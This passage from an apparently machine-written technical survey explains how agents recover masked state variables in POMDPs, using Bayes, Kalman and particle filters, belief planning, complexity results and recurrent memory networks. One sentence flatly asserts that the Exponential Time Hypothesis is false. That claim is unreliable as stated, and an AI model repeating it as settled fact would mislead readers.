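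‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁,

where γ is positive and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. If two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction γ of it. A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and otherwise a random one, has γ = 1/2.

Under this condition, an agent can start from a uniform guess about the state and update it using only a short window of recent observations and actions. The difference between the resulting belief and the one calculated from the whole history shrinks exponentially, on average, as the window gets longer. A planner can therefore use short windows to find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A sequel, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), extends this to agents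 that have to learn the model.

γ can be 0 even when every two states produce different distributions of observations. Suppose state A shows 1 or 2 with equal probability, B shows 3 or 4, C shows 1 or 3, and D shows 2 or 4. An agent equally unsure between A and B expects the same observations as one equally unsure between C and D. Golowich and colleagues argued that planning remains hard when only pairs of states differ, and that their own algorithm could not be much faster. Both arguments assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. That conjecture is false, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) discuss in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They show that a weaker hypothesis, which remains plausible, supports the usual method of proving such limits.

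The table compares the conditions with the designer's question of whether the history determines the hidden variable. In the last row, the state is redrawn at random from two possibilities at every step, and a sensor reports it correctly 75% of the time. The agent will misidentify the state a quarter of the time however long the history, even though γ is 1/2.

| Environment | History determines the variable | Decodable | Weakly revealing | γ-observable |
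|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of four cells | Yes, from the second observation | Yes, after the first step, with m = 2 | Yes, with m = 2 | No |
| Ring of two cells | No | No | No | No |
| Light at the start of a corridor | Yes | Not with a short window | Not with a short window | No |
| Combination lock with known rules | Yes | Not with a short window | Not with a short window | No |
| Coin seen one step late | No | No | Yes, with m = 2 | No |
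| Reshuffled states, 75% sensor | No | No | Yes, with m = 1 | Yes |

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a weaker condition that masks can meet. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some method of guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. Computing the best possible γ is NP-hard, but a standard linear programme finds the best ρ quickly. If each observation is compatible with at most m states, picking one of them at random gives ρ = 1/m.

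Dobson and colleagues give a planning algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ. With ρ = 1/2, the chance of seven wrong guesses in a row is below 1%. The planner cannot identify which guess was right, so it tracks the probability that the last correct one came one step ago, two steps ago and so on. It can compute the current belief from each of those starting points.

A mask that hides a direction has ρ = 1/2 on both rings, even though no agent can ever find the direction on the two-cell ring. ρ-decodability is therefore no evidence that the agent can recover the variable. It does mean that a designer who masks a variable with only a few possible values should not rely on the mask to make planning too hard.

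### Accuracy and learning

A system can pass the rank test even when measurement error makes the masked variable hard to estimate in practice. If the sensor read the cart's position every millisecond, the rows would be [1, 0] and [1, 0.001], which still have rank 2. But with an error of 1 cm in each reading, the velocity calculated from two successive readings would be off by about 14 m/s, although an estimator that combines many readings does better.

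Even when the history determines the masked variable, a learning agent may not recover it. Song and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the full state of simulated walking robots from their last one to five camera images. The largest errors were mostly in the angular velocities of the limbs. On a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, the error was 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle and 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow. Errors were also larger in the first few steps of an episode. The history may still contain the ankle's velocity, because the networks did not receive the robots' past actions and, as Song and colleagues caution, may have been too small or poorly trained.

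## Computing the best estimate when the dynamics are known

A designer who knows the dynamics can measure how much a history reveals by computing the belief, which contains all the information the history gives about the present state. The history-level entropy H(Mₜ | history) is the average entropy of the masked variable under the belief, and no method of guessing from the same history can be right more often than choosing the most probable value. The exact belief therefore sets the limit on what an agent could recover under a given policy.

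### Predict and correct

A procedure called the Bayes filter computes the belief one step at a time. Let b(s) be the probability of state s before the agent acts, and let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a moves the environment from s to s′. The filter first predicts the new state:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

The agent then receives an observation o, and the filter corrects the prediction. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of s′ is proportional to its predicted probability times the probability of o in that state:

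b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / P(o).

Here P(o) is the sum of O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The four-cell corridor illustrates both steps. When the robot first tries to move east, the prediction step assigns the four cells probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot then does not see the goal, which rules out cell 3. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.67, gives the 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 that Kaelbling and colleagues report. When a mask adds no sensor noise, the correction always deletes the states that the observation rules out and rescales the rest.

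The observation o has to include any reward the agent receives. Theoretical papers often leave rewards out of the observation. For example, *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) uses a model in which the controller never observes its rewards.

### More readings of the cart

Suppose the cart's motor is off, so that it coasts at constant velocity, and the agent starts with no idea of its position or velocity. The agent has readings y₁, …, yₙ taken at times t₁, …, tₙ. If the sensor errors are independent and normally distributed, the most probable velocity is the slope of the straight line that best fits the readings by least squares:

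v̂ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average time. Each reading has an error of σ, so the slope has an error of σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². When the readings are Δt apart, the sum under the root equals Δt² n(n² − 1)/12, and the error in the velocity is

σ / (Δt √(n(n² − 1)/12)).

With σ = 1 cm and Δt = 0.1 s, the error in the velocity estimate is 14 cm/s from two readings and 1.1 cm/s from ten. Extra readings average out the noise and also lengthen the time over which the cart moves. Doubling a large number of readings therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8, whereas averaging alone would cut it by a factor of 1.4.

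With the sensor that reads the position every millisecond, using a thousand readings over one second reduces the error from 14 m/s to 0.11 cm/s if the readings' errors are independent. A running motor does not change these figures as long as the agent knows its own actions.

### Random pushes and the Kalman filter

Wind and bumps in the rail also push a real cart, so its velocity keeps changing and older readings become less relevant. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman described in 1960, is the Bayes filter for linear systems with normally distributed noise. In these systems, a belief that starts normal stays normal, so the agent needs to store only the belief's mean x̂ and covariance matrix P. P describes how large the errors in position and velocity are likely to be and how they are correlated.

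With A, B and C as in the rank test, the prediction is

x̂⁻ = Ax̂ + Bu
P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q,

where Q is the covariance of the random pushes. The correction is

K = P⁻Cᵀ / (CP⁻Cᵀ + R)
x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(y − Cx̂⁻)
P = (I − KC)P⁻,

where R is the variance of the sensor error, I is the identity matrix and K, the gain, determines how far a surprising reading moves the estimate.

Suppose each push lasts one interval of 0.1 s and changes the velocity by a random amount, typically 1 cm/s. After a few seconds the gain settles at 0.36 for position and 0.8 per second for velocity. If the measured position is then 1 cm ahead of the prediction, the filter moves its position estimate forward by 0.36 cm and raises its velocity estimate by 0.8 cm/s. It can correct the velocity even though the sensor never measures it, because a cart that has gone further than expected was probably moving faster than estimated.

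The table gives the error in the velocity estimate, in cm/s, for pushes of different sizes.

| Readings | No pushes | Pushes of 1 cm/s | Pushes of 10 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 10 |

The error in the velocity estimate shrinks towards zero if there are no pushes, but with pushes of 1 cm/s it stops shrinking at 2 cm/s. At that point, each push raises the variance of the estimate from 4 to 5 cm²/s², and the next reading brings it back to 4. No agent can reduce the error further by watching for longer or having a better memory.

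The equations for P don't include the readings or the actions, so a designer can calculate these limits before running any agent. A designer who needs an error of at least 10 cm/s in the velocity estimate can get it by shaking the cart as well as masking, but not by masking alone. Shaking also makes the cart harder to control.

A Kalman filter needs little computing power. Apollo's navigation computer ran one with about 2,000 words of writable memory. An accurate model matters more. Suppose the filter assumes no pushes (Q = 0), but the cart receives pushes of 1 cm/s. After 100 readings, the filter estimates its velocity error at 0.03 cm/s, although the pushes in the last second alone have typically changed the velocity by 3 cm/s. Its gain has also fallen close to zero, so new readings barely correct the estimate.

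If the noise is not normally distributed but its mean and covariance are known, the Kalman filter is still the best linear estimator. A nonlinear estimator may do better, so the filter's error is no longer a lower bound on an agent's error.

### Particle filters

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it often can't represent a belief accurately. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost certainly in the northeast corner of a building, but on either the fourth or the seventh floor. A Kalman filter would put its best estimate somewhere between those floors. A belief about the pendulum's masked angle can also have two peaks, at 30 and 150 degrees.

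A particle filter represents the belief by a set of guesses at the complete state, called particles. To predict, the filter runs each particle through a simulator with its own random disturbances. To correct, it weights each particle by the probability of the actual observation in that state. It then draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights. As the number of particles grows, the fraction in any region approaches that region's true probability, whatever the shape of the belief. The method needs only a simulator and a formula for the weights.

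The method fails when few particles match the evidence. Suppose a filter starts with 1,000 particles spread evenly over a 10 m rail, with random velocities between −1 and 1 m/s. The first reading is accurate to 1 cm, so only about four particles lie within 2 cm of it. After resampling, nearly all the particles are copies of those four or so, with only about four different velocities. If nothing pushes the cart at random, copies of the same particle never separate. The second reading eliminates most of the wrong velocities and may leave only one, so the filter's belief looks certain even though the remaining velocity can easily be 10 or 20 cm/s off.

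Adding small random changes to the particles helps, as does using the reading to choose where to place them, but the number of particles needed still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables that the observations constrain. With one cart, four in a thousand particles matched the first reading. With two independent carts, about sixteen in a million would match both readings. A designer who uses a particle filter to measure leakage should repeat the calculation with more particles until the answer stops changing, because a collapsed filter can miss information that the observations contain.

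### From a belief to an action

Kaelbling and colleagues divide a planner into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which assigns an action to each belief. Control theorists have proved that for linear systems with normally distributed noise and a cost quadratic in the error, the best policy treats the estimated state as if it were the true one.

The cart's task does not quite fit these conditions, since its motor has limited power and its reward depends on being within 2 cm of the mark, but the same approach works well. At 50 cm/s, the cart needs 6.3 cm to stop. If the velocity estimate is off by up to 14 cm/s, the true stopping distance may be anywhere from about 3 to 10 cm. If it is off by at most 2 cm/s, the agent can predict the distance to within about half a centimetre, which is accurate enough to stop within 2 cm of the mark.

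In general, a planner has to find the value V(b) of each belief, meaning the expected total reward from there under the best policy:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(bₐₒ) ],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and bₐₒ is the belief that the Bayes filter produces after action a and observation o. This is the equation for an ordinary MDP with beliefs in place of states.

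Suppose an agent faces two closed doors. Opening the correct one earns 10 points, opening the wrong one loses 10, and either ends the task. The agent can also wait, which scores 0, or check which door is correct, which loses 1 point. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If b is the probability that the left-hand door is correct, opening it is worth 10b − 10(1 − b) = 20b − 10, and opening the right-hand door is worth 10 − 20b. Checking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for any b. The agent should therefore check if b is between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise open the door that is more likely to be correct.

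Each of these plans has a value that is a straight-line function of b, and V(b) is the highest of the lines. For any fixed number of steps, V is a bowl shape made of flat pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Planners can instead cover the space of beliefs with a grid, but the grid grows quickly with the number of states. In steps of 0.1, it contains 92,378 beliefs for ten states and about 20 million for twenty. Practical planners concentrate on beliefs that the agent is likely to reach. One of them, heuristic search value iteration, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and narrows the gap as far as the user wants, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. The guarantee that it can narrow the gap this far depends on discounting.

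A much cheaper shortcut, QMDP, goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) and their paper *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The planner first solves the problem as if the state were visible. This gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then averages over the belief and picks the action with the largest

Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

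The average takes account of uncertainty about the current state but assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after one action, so QMDP gives an action no credit for the information it reveals. At the doors, QMDP values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it assumes that the agent will know the right door at the next step. It values getting the information, which carries a penalty, at 8, and opening a door at even odds at 0. The agent therefore waits forever, because waiting reveals nothing about which door is right.

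This hardly matters on the cart, because the agent receives position readings whatever it does. A poor result from a QMDP planner is therefore informative about a mask only if the agent does not have to choose its actions to gather information.

The solution with a visible state is still useful as an upper bound. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out in an appendix that V lies between the value with no observations and the value with full observation. At even odds, the doors are worth 10 points to an agent that can see the answer and 0 to one that can learn nothing. The perfect planner gets 8, so the mask lowers its score by 2 points.

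### How hard planning is

Algorithms can find the best policy in polynomial time for all the objectives below when the state is visible, but the difficulty depends on the objective if the state is partly hidden.

| Objective | Finding the exact best value | Approximating it |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard for some fixed error |
| Discounted reward without end | No algorithm | Possible to any precision |
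| Probability of ever reaching a goal | No algorithm | No algorithm, even to within 1/3 |
| Long-run average reward | No algorithm | No algorithm |

The first row comes from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, who proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that even after unlimited preparation, an agent with polynomial time and memory at each step most likely could not carry out the optimal policy. According to Dobson and colleagues, the hardness result holds even when the observations are deterministic, as they are under a mask without noise. The original result ruled out only extremely accurate approximations, but Golowich and colleagues cite later proofs that also rule out approximations within a fixed error. They also note that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so planning is hard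 even when the agent ignores the history.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can decide, for every problem without a time limit, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They proved the same for thresholds on discounted reward, and their abstract extended the results to approximation in general. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), limits the approximation claim to undiscounted objectives.

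That limit matters because most reinforcement learning uses discounting. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that ignoring everything after N steps changes the discounted return by at most γᴺ max|r| / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards of magnitude at most 1, looking 66 steps ahead keeps the error below 0.01. This makes approximation possible in principle, but two possible observations per step give 2⁶⁶ sequences to consider.

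These results are about choosing actions, while recovering a masked variable requires only the belief. They don't show that the variable stays hidden, and an agent can know it exactly and still lack an optimal plan. With S states, updating the belief takes about S² multiplications per step, even in a POMDP for which no algorithm can find the best plan.

They are also worst-case results, which rule out one algorithm that works on every POMDP but don't show how hard any particular POMDP is. The undecidability proofs cover the extreme case in which the agent observes nothing, unlike a control problem where a cart reports its position every tenth of a second. Golowich and colleagues criticize the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs for the same limitation.

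Theorists have found algorithms for the hardest objectives in the table for some classes of masks. Fijalkow and colleagues show how to approximate the probability of reaching a goal when an agent that knows the current state will always know it from then on. This covers the ring with a hidden direction, since the direction never changes and the agent sees each new cell. Asadi and colleagues do the same for long-run average reward when every step has some chance of revealing the exact state. Their algorithm takes exponential time, and they prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

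Recovery can be hard to compute when the state has many variables. Forty on-off switches have about a trillion possible states, so a table giving the probability of each is impractical. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller used approximate beliefs in *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States* because exact beliefs are intractable in larger problems. But if the switches do not affect each other and each has its own sensor, forty separate beliefs are enough. A designer who wants to rely on inference being hard to compute needs a problem that is hard in typical cases, as breaking a cipher is meant to be, and leaving velocity out of an observation does not create one.

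## Training a memory network to recover the variable

The Bayes filter needs the environment's probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment usually does not have. The agent can still learn from experience what to remember. To test a mask against such an agent, a designer gives it masked observations and a network with memory, trains the memory together with the policy, and compares the agent's score with the scores of some agents that receive less information and others that receive more.

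### How reward trains a memory

The network learns to recover the hidden velocity without being given its true value. Most agents of this kind have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Both read the memory. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training adjusts the agent's weights, including those that write to the memory, to make that action more likely in similar situations. On the cart, an agent that ignores velocity keeps overshooting the mark. If its memory happens to depend slightly on the difference between successive readings, it can brake a little better, and training strengthens that dependence.

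Backpropagation through time calculates these adjustments by tracing each decision back through the network to the observations that influenced it. Tracing back through a whole episode takes a lot of computation, so designers usually split episodes into stretches of, for example, 64 steps. The network then gets no direct training signal to store information that becomes useful only after the stretch ends.

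Han, Doya and Tani (2019), in *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks*, point out that the network must learn to represent the hidden state while also learning to earn reward with that representation. The critic makes this harder because it learns partly from its own estimates, which keep changing.

### Choosing a memory

The simplest method is to stack the last few observations as input to an ordinary network. Ten stacked readings are enough for a good estimate of the coasting cart's velocity. But the input grows with each observation, and the agent has no access to anything that happened before the window. Han and colleagues tested this limitation with a wheeled robot that had to reach three targets in a fixed order. Its sensors gave the distance and direction of each target but not which one came next. An agent whose actor received only a few recent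 observations struggled, while one with a recurrent network eventually succeeded almost every time.

A gated recurrent network keeps a fixed-size memory and learns when to overwrite it. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give the update for a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU):

h̃ₜ = tanh(Woₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)
hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ.

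Here hₜ is the memory, h̃ₜ is a candidate for its new contents, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. W, U and b are learned weights. The network calculates the gates rₜ and zₜ from the current observation and the old memory, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. The gate rₜ controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate, and zₜ controls how much of the old memory the candidate replaces.

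In the corridor with a red or green light at the start, a good network sets its gate z close to 1 at the light and close to 0 for the next hundred steps. If z stayed at 0.1 throughout, only about 0.003% of the original signal would remain by the time the agent reached the doors. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Bakker used in 2001, also has learned gates.

*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes how Hausknecht and Stone replaced stacked Atari frames with an LSTM in 2015. Their agent received one frame at a time, matched the score of the stacked version and coped better with missing information. The 2026 paper also describes two drawbacks of recurrent networks. Having to process a sequence one step at a time slows their training, and all the information they keep has to fit into a memory of fixed size.

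A transformer avoids both problems by keeping a record of each past step within a window. For every decision, it calculates a weight for each record and takes the weighted sum. It can put nearly all the weight on the record of the coloured light, which does not fade as more steps pass. The computation needed to compare every step with every other grows with the square of the window's length. Early transformers were also hard to train with reinforcement learning. According to *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a version called Gated Transformer-XL made training more stable by adding gates and reordering the layers.

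Linear recurrences are the fourth option. The linear recurrent unit has the update

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Boₜ,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix, so each entry of the memory is multiplied by its own number λ at every step. These numbers are usually complex, with a magnitude below 1. The magnitude sets how fast old observations fade, and the angle makes the entry oscillate. Since the update contains no gates or other nonlinear functions, hₜ is just a weighted sum of past observations, and a computer can calculate many steps in parallel. An ordinary network then reads the memory.

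The agent can estimate the cart's velocity with a single linear unit as its memory. The unit keeps a running average h of the position readings y, with hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + 0.2yₜ. When the cart coasts, this average trails it by the distance the cart covers in 0.4 s, which is 20 cm at 50 cm/s. The agent therefore estimates the velocity by subtracting the average from the latest reading and dividing by 0.4 s. After about thirty readings, when the starting value of h no longer matters, the error is 2.1 cm/s, compared with 14 cm/s for an estimate from only two readings.

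Two units can do better still. The Kalman filter for the cart becomes a linear recurrence once its gain has settled. Each new estimate is then a fixed matrix times the old one, plus fixed multiples of the latest reading and action. With random pushes of 1 cm/s, two complex units with λ of magnitude 0.8 can hold the same information as the filter. A linear memory can therefore be as accurate as the filter for this cart, as long as training finds the right weights.

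### The masked-control tasks

Han and colleagues proposed the position-only and velocity-only tasks that later researchers adopted. The two small tasks were swinging a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a cart. The others involved walking robots with many joints. Han's group compared a memoryless agent, an LSTM agent, and their own method, which trains a separate model to predict observations and gives the model's internal state to the policy.

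The memoryless agent failed on the masked versions of the small tasks. On the robots, the LSTM agent did about as well as the new method when the mask hid velocities, but much worse when only velocities were visible. It also did poorly on the pendulum when only angular velocity was visible. Han and colleagues suggested that the periodicity of the angle may have been the problem.

Results like these gave plain recurrent agents a reputation for being weak. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, showed that the weak results were largely due to poor implementation. They tuned a recurrent agent and tested it on 21 environments that the designers of specialised methods had used. It matched or beat those methods on 18. It also beat Han and colleagues' method on seven of the eight masked robot tasks when both had 500,000 steps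 of experience. On two of the position-only robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, it reached more than 80% of the score of an agent given the full state.

Ni and colleagues used the same settings for every task in a benchmark, then changed one setting at a time. The table gives the largest improvements they found on the masked robots.

| Task | Change | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only Ant | Different learning algorithm (SAC instead of TD3) | 311 | 2,124 |
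| Velocity-only Walker | Training on stretches of 5 steps instead of 64 | 121 | 264 |
| Position-only Walker | Past rewards added to the agent's input | 982 | 1,345 |

Only the last change gave the agent more information. Ni and colleagues suggest that the rewards helped reveal the speed of the robot's body, which the mask had removed. The other two changes did not alter the mask or the agent's observations, yet one of them multiplied the return by almost seven. The gain on velocity-only Walker probably came from the shorter stretches making the network easier to train. A longer memory is unlikely to explain it, since shorter stretches make long-term dependencies harder to learn.

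Another important choice was whether the actor and critic should share one recurrent network. When they did, their gradients differed greatly in size, and the critic's probably overwhelmed the actor's. Giving each its own recurrent network solved this. Han and colleagues' LSTM agent used a shared network and received no past actions, so its weak results on velocity-only tasks are poor evidence of what those masks hide. Ni and colleagues found that the choice between LSTMs and GRUs generally made little difference.

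### The memory-gap test

A recurrent agent can score well without recovering the masked variable, because the task may be easy even with the variable hidden, or the recurrent network may learn better for other reasons. Tao and colleagues therefore propose first checking whether an environment is "memory improvable", meaning that it has a memory gap. If it does, an agent that closes part of the gap has probably used its history to do so.

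Keeping the agents similar is hard. In the comparison described earlier, Tao and colleagues trained each agent 30 times, and masked recurrent agents beat full-state memoryless ones on position-only Ant and Walker. But the agents differed in both the information they received and the type of network they used, and a recurrent network can help even when there is nothing to remember. In RockSample, where a rover tests rocks from a distance, Tao and colleagues gave a recurrent network to the agent that already had a full record of its past tests, because it learned better that way.

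Testing all four combinations of information and network separates the two effects. Suppose they earn the following returns.

| What the agent receives | Memoryless network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Masked observations | 400 | 1,100 |
| Full state | 900 | 1,500 |

The mask lowers performance by 500 for the memoryless agents and by 400 for the recurrent agents. Comparing the masked recurrent agent with the full-state memoryless agent wrongly suggests that the mask improves performance by 200, because the two agents also have different networks. The recurrent network adds 600 even when the agent receives the full state and has nothing to recover, so perhaps only 100 of the 700 it adds under the mask comes from remembering.

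Tao and colleagues included velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah in their benchmark because both passed their test, showing a clear gap between memoryless agents with and without the missing positions. In the benchmark, the full-state agents also used recurrent networks. Two kinds of recurrent agent and a transformer all scored between the masked memoryless agent and the full-state agent. Learning to add up velocities therefore helped, but none of the three recovered everything that the full state offered.

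Memory may not be able to close the whole gap. In the game Battleship, the player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. Tao and colleagues distinguish a player who sees only whether the last shot hit, a player who sees a record of all shots, and a player who also sees the ships. A perfect memory would give the first player the record of all shots, but not the positions of the ships. For their benchmark, they therefore used the calculated score of a player who chooses the best shots based on a belief about where the ships are. Likewise, in the two-door example from the previous section, a memory agent that earns 8 has closed as much of the gap as it can.

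A designer can measure how much of the gap an agent has closed with

(memory agent − masked memoryless agent) / (reference agent − masked memoryless agent),

where the reference is the belief-based agent if the designer can compute it, and otherwise an agent with the full state. If the full-state agent is the reference, a fraction below 1 does not prove that the agent missed anything in its history.

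The fraction also becomes unreliable when the gap is small. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) reports a small experiment in which agents guessed a hidden label, +1 or −1, from a series of noisy readings. A correct guess earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and each step of waiting deducted 0.05. Over three runs, a memoryless agent averaged 0.909 and a recurrent agent 0.924. The history contains far more evidence about the label than a single reading does, but a memoryless agent can wait for a reading extreme enough to make the label clear. The small gap means that memory was hardly needed to score well, but it doesn't show how much the history revealed about the label.

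### What else can change the gap

**Network width.** Tao and colleagues trained agents with 32, 64 and 256 units per layer on velocity-only Walker. Agents with wider networks earned more reward, though the second increase in width helped less than the first. If the memory agent has a larger network than the memoryless agent, a benefit of the extra capacity may be mistaken for a benefit of memory. Tao and colleagues therefore adjusted the transformer's size when they compared it with a recurrent agent on several of their tasks, so that both had about the same number of weights.

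**Parallel environments.** Training programs usually run many copies of an environment at once and combine their experience. Tao and colleagues compared 64 copies with 256, over the same total number of steps, in a maze where the agent saw only the six squares in front of it. Using 256 copies generally gave better results despite fewer network updates, because each update used more varied experience.

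An agent tuned over many settings has an advantage over one that uses the defaults. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, agents with access to the hidden state often scored below the recurrent agents. Many of the agents with access used settings chosen for the recurrent agents, and Ni and colleagues expected the result to reverse with proper tuning. Tao and colleagues also blame poor tuning for an earlier benchmark result in which memory seemed not to help in Battleship. Every agent in the comparison, including the reference agent, should get the same tuning effort.

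Results also vary by chance because training starts from random weights. Ni and colleagues' return of 982 on position-only Walker is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of 339, so its standard error is about 170. Thirty runs would reduce that to about 62. Tao and colleagues chose their settings using a few runs of each, then trained the chosen agents again 30 times so that a lucky run during tuning would not count towards the final result.

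The training signal can also matter. Some designers give the agent a bonus for visiting new situations. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that earlier memory benchmarks kept the training signal fixed, so they could not show how such a bonus affects performance gaps between architectures.

It also helps to test the memory network on a task where the current observation is sufficient. *μVLA* (2026) added recurrence to a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. On tasks of this kind, the recurrent model succeeded 96.2% of the time, matching or exceeding the memoryless version, though neither was consistently ahead. A designer who finds no consistent difference on such tasks can more confidently attribute a gain under a mask to memory.

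### Memories that nobody trained

Wang and colleagues tested whether the recurrent part needs training. They kept its weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the agent, including the layers that read the memory. They ran this agent ten times on each of seven position-only and velocity-only versions of four simulated control tasks.

| Recurrent unit | Average return when trained | Average return when frozen | Share kept |
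|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 831.9 | 791.8 | 95% |
| GRU | 842.8 | 772.9 | 92% |

The running average of the cart's position shows why this can work. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the average trail the cart by 0.9 s instead of 0.4 s. The agent can still recover the velocity by dividing the gap between the cart's current position and the average by 0.9 s instead of 0.4 s, and the error falls to 1.0 cm/s. Almost any value of λ leaves some information about the velocity in the memory, and the layers that read the memory can learn to extract it.

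A random memory has limits, particularly over long periods. Wang and colleagues showed agents a single bit and asked them to recall it after a delay that doubled each time. The trained linear memory was perfect up to 512 steps, the frozen one up to 256, and both kinds of GRU up to 128. They also cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed on tasks that required counting. Recovering a position from velocities is similar, since the agent must add up its observations without letting the old ones fade. With λ = 0.99, a displacement from a hundred steps ago contributes only 37% of its original value.

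Reading the memory still requires training. On 18 other memory tasks, the frozen linear agent scored 0.464 when Wang and colleagues trained the layers between its recurrent units, but 0.392 when they froze those layers too. The trained linear agent scored 0.458.

The averages for the robots weaken the argument that a mask will keep a variable hidden because the agent has to learn what to remember. A network with random weights may store a masked velocity without being trained to. The averages do not measure how much any agent gained from memory, which would require a comparison with memoryless agents trained in the same way.

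### When a linear memory can hold the exact belief

The success of linear recurrences is surprising because Bayes' rule is not linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear recurrence can still reproduce the exact belief if the environment has finitely many states and moves between them deterministically.

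Their argument uses logarithms. These turn the multiplication in the Bayes filter's correction step into an addition, but they do not normally simplify the sum in its prediction step. But if every state leads to exactly one state and no two lead to the same one, there is nothing to sum. Prediction simply moves each state's score to the next state's place. The update is then

wₜ = Pwₜ₋₁ + ℓ(oₜ),

where w holds one score per state, P rearranges the scores, and ℓ(o) lists the log-probability of the observation in each state. To turn the scores into the belief, the agent takes their exponentials and divides by the total.

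The ring of four cells with a hidden direction meets this condition. It has eight states, one for each combination of cell and direction. Suppose the camera reports the right cell with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. After readings of cells 1, 2 and 3, the score for an object that went clockwise from cell 1 is 3 ln 0.7. The score for one that went anticlockwise from cell 1, through cell 4, is 2 ln 0.7 + ln 0.1. The difference is ln 7, so the clockwise path is seven times as likely as the anticlockwise one.

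If the agent's actions affect how the environment changes, P must depend on the action. The simple linear unit above cannot do this, but newer kinds have a Λ that depends on the input. The network that prepares the observations must also learn to produce the log-probabilities ℓ(o).

Most environments are not perfectly deterministic. Zhao and colleagues therefore also studied environments that depart from their usual course with a small probability, of order ε. They let old scores fade:

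wₜ = (1 − δ)Pwₜ₋₁ + δℓ(oₜ).

If δ is too small, the agent relies on outdated evidence for too long after an unexpected move, and if it is too large, the agent relies too much on the latest noisy observation. When δ is proportional to 1/log(1/ε) and small enough, the long-run probability of picking the wrong state is at most of order ε log(1/ε), the same rate as for the exact Bayes filter. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes this term about seven times smaller.

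The second result holds only under conditions that some masks break. When actions play no part, any two states that the environment keeps moving between must eventually lead to different observation probabilities. The ring of four cells meets this condition, and the ring of two correctly fails it. When the agent's actions affect the environment, the proof requires every pair of states to differ in their immediate observation probabilities. A mask that drops a variable breaks this requirement, just as it breaks the weakly revealing condition for single observations. A linear memory may still work under such a mask, but the result no longer guarantees it. The exact result for deterministic environments does not need immediate observation probabilities to differ.

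Zhao and colleagues tested how close training comes to these constructions. Their agent moved around a ring of twelve positions and saw only the number of one of four beacons, usually a nearby one. Each move had a 5% chance of falling short and a 5% chance of going too far. Agents that received the exact belief earned the most reward. A linear filter built from the known probabilities also did well. A standard linear memory trained from scratch did worse, even with 256 units instead of 12, so training did not find a linear memory as good as the filter.

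In very random environments, past observations say little about the current state, so the choice of memory matters little.

### Why a failed run proves little

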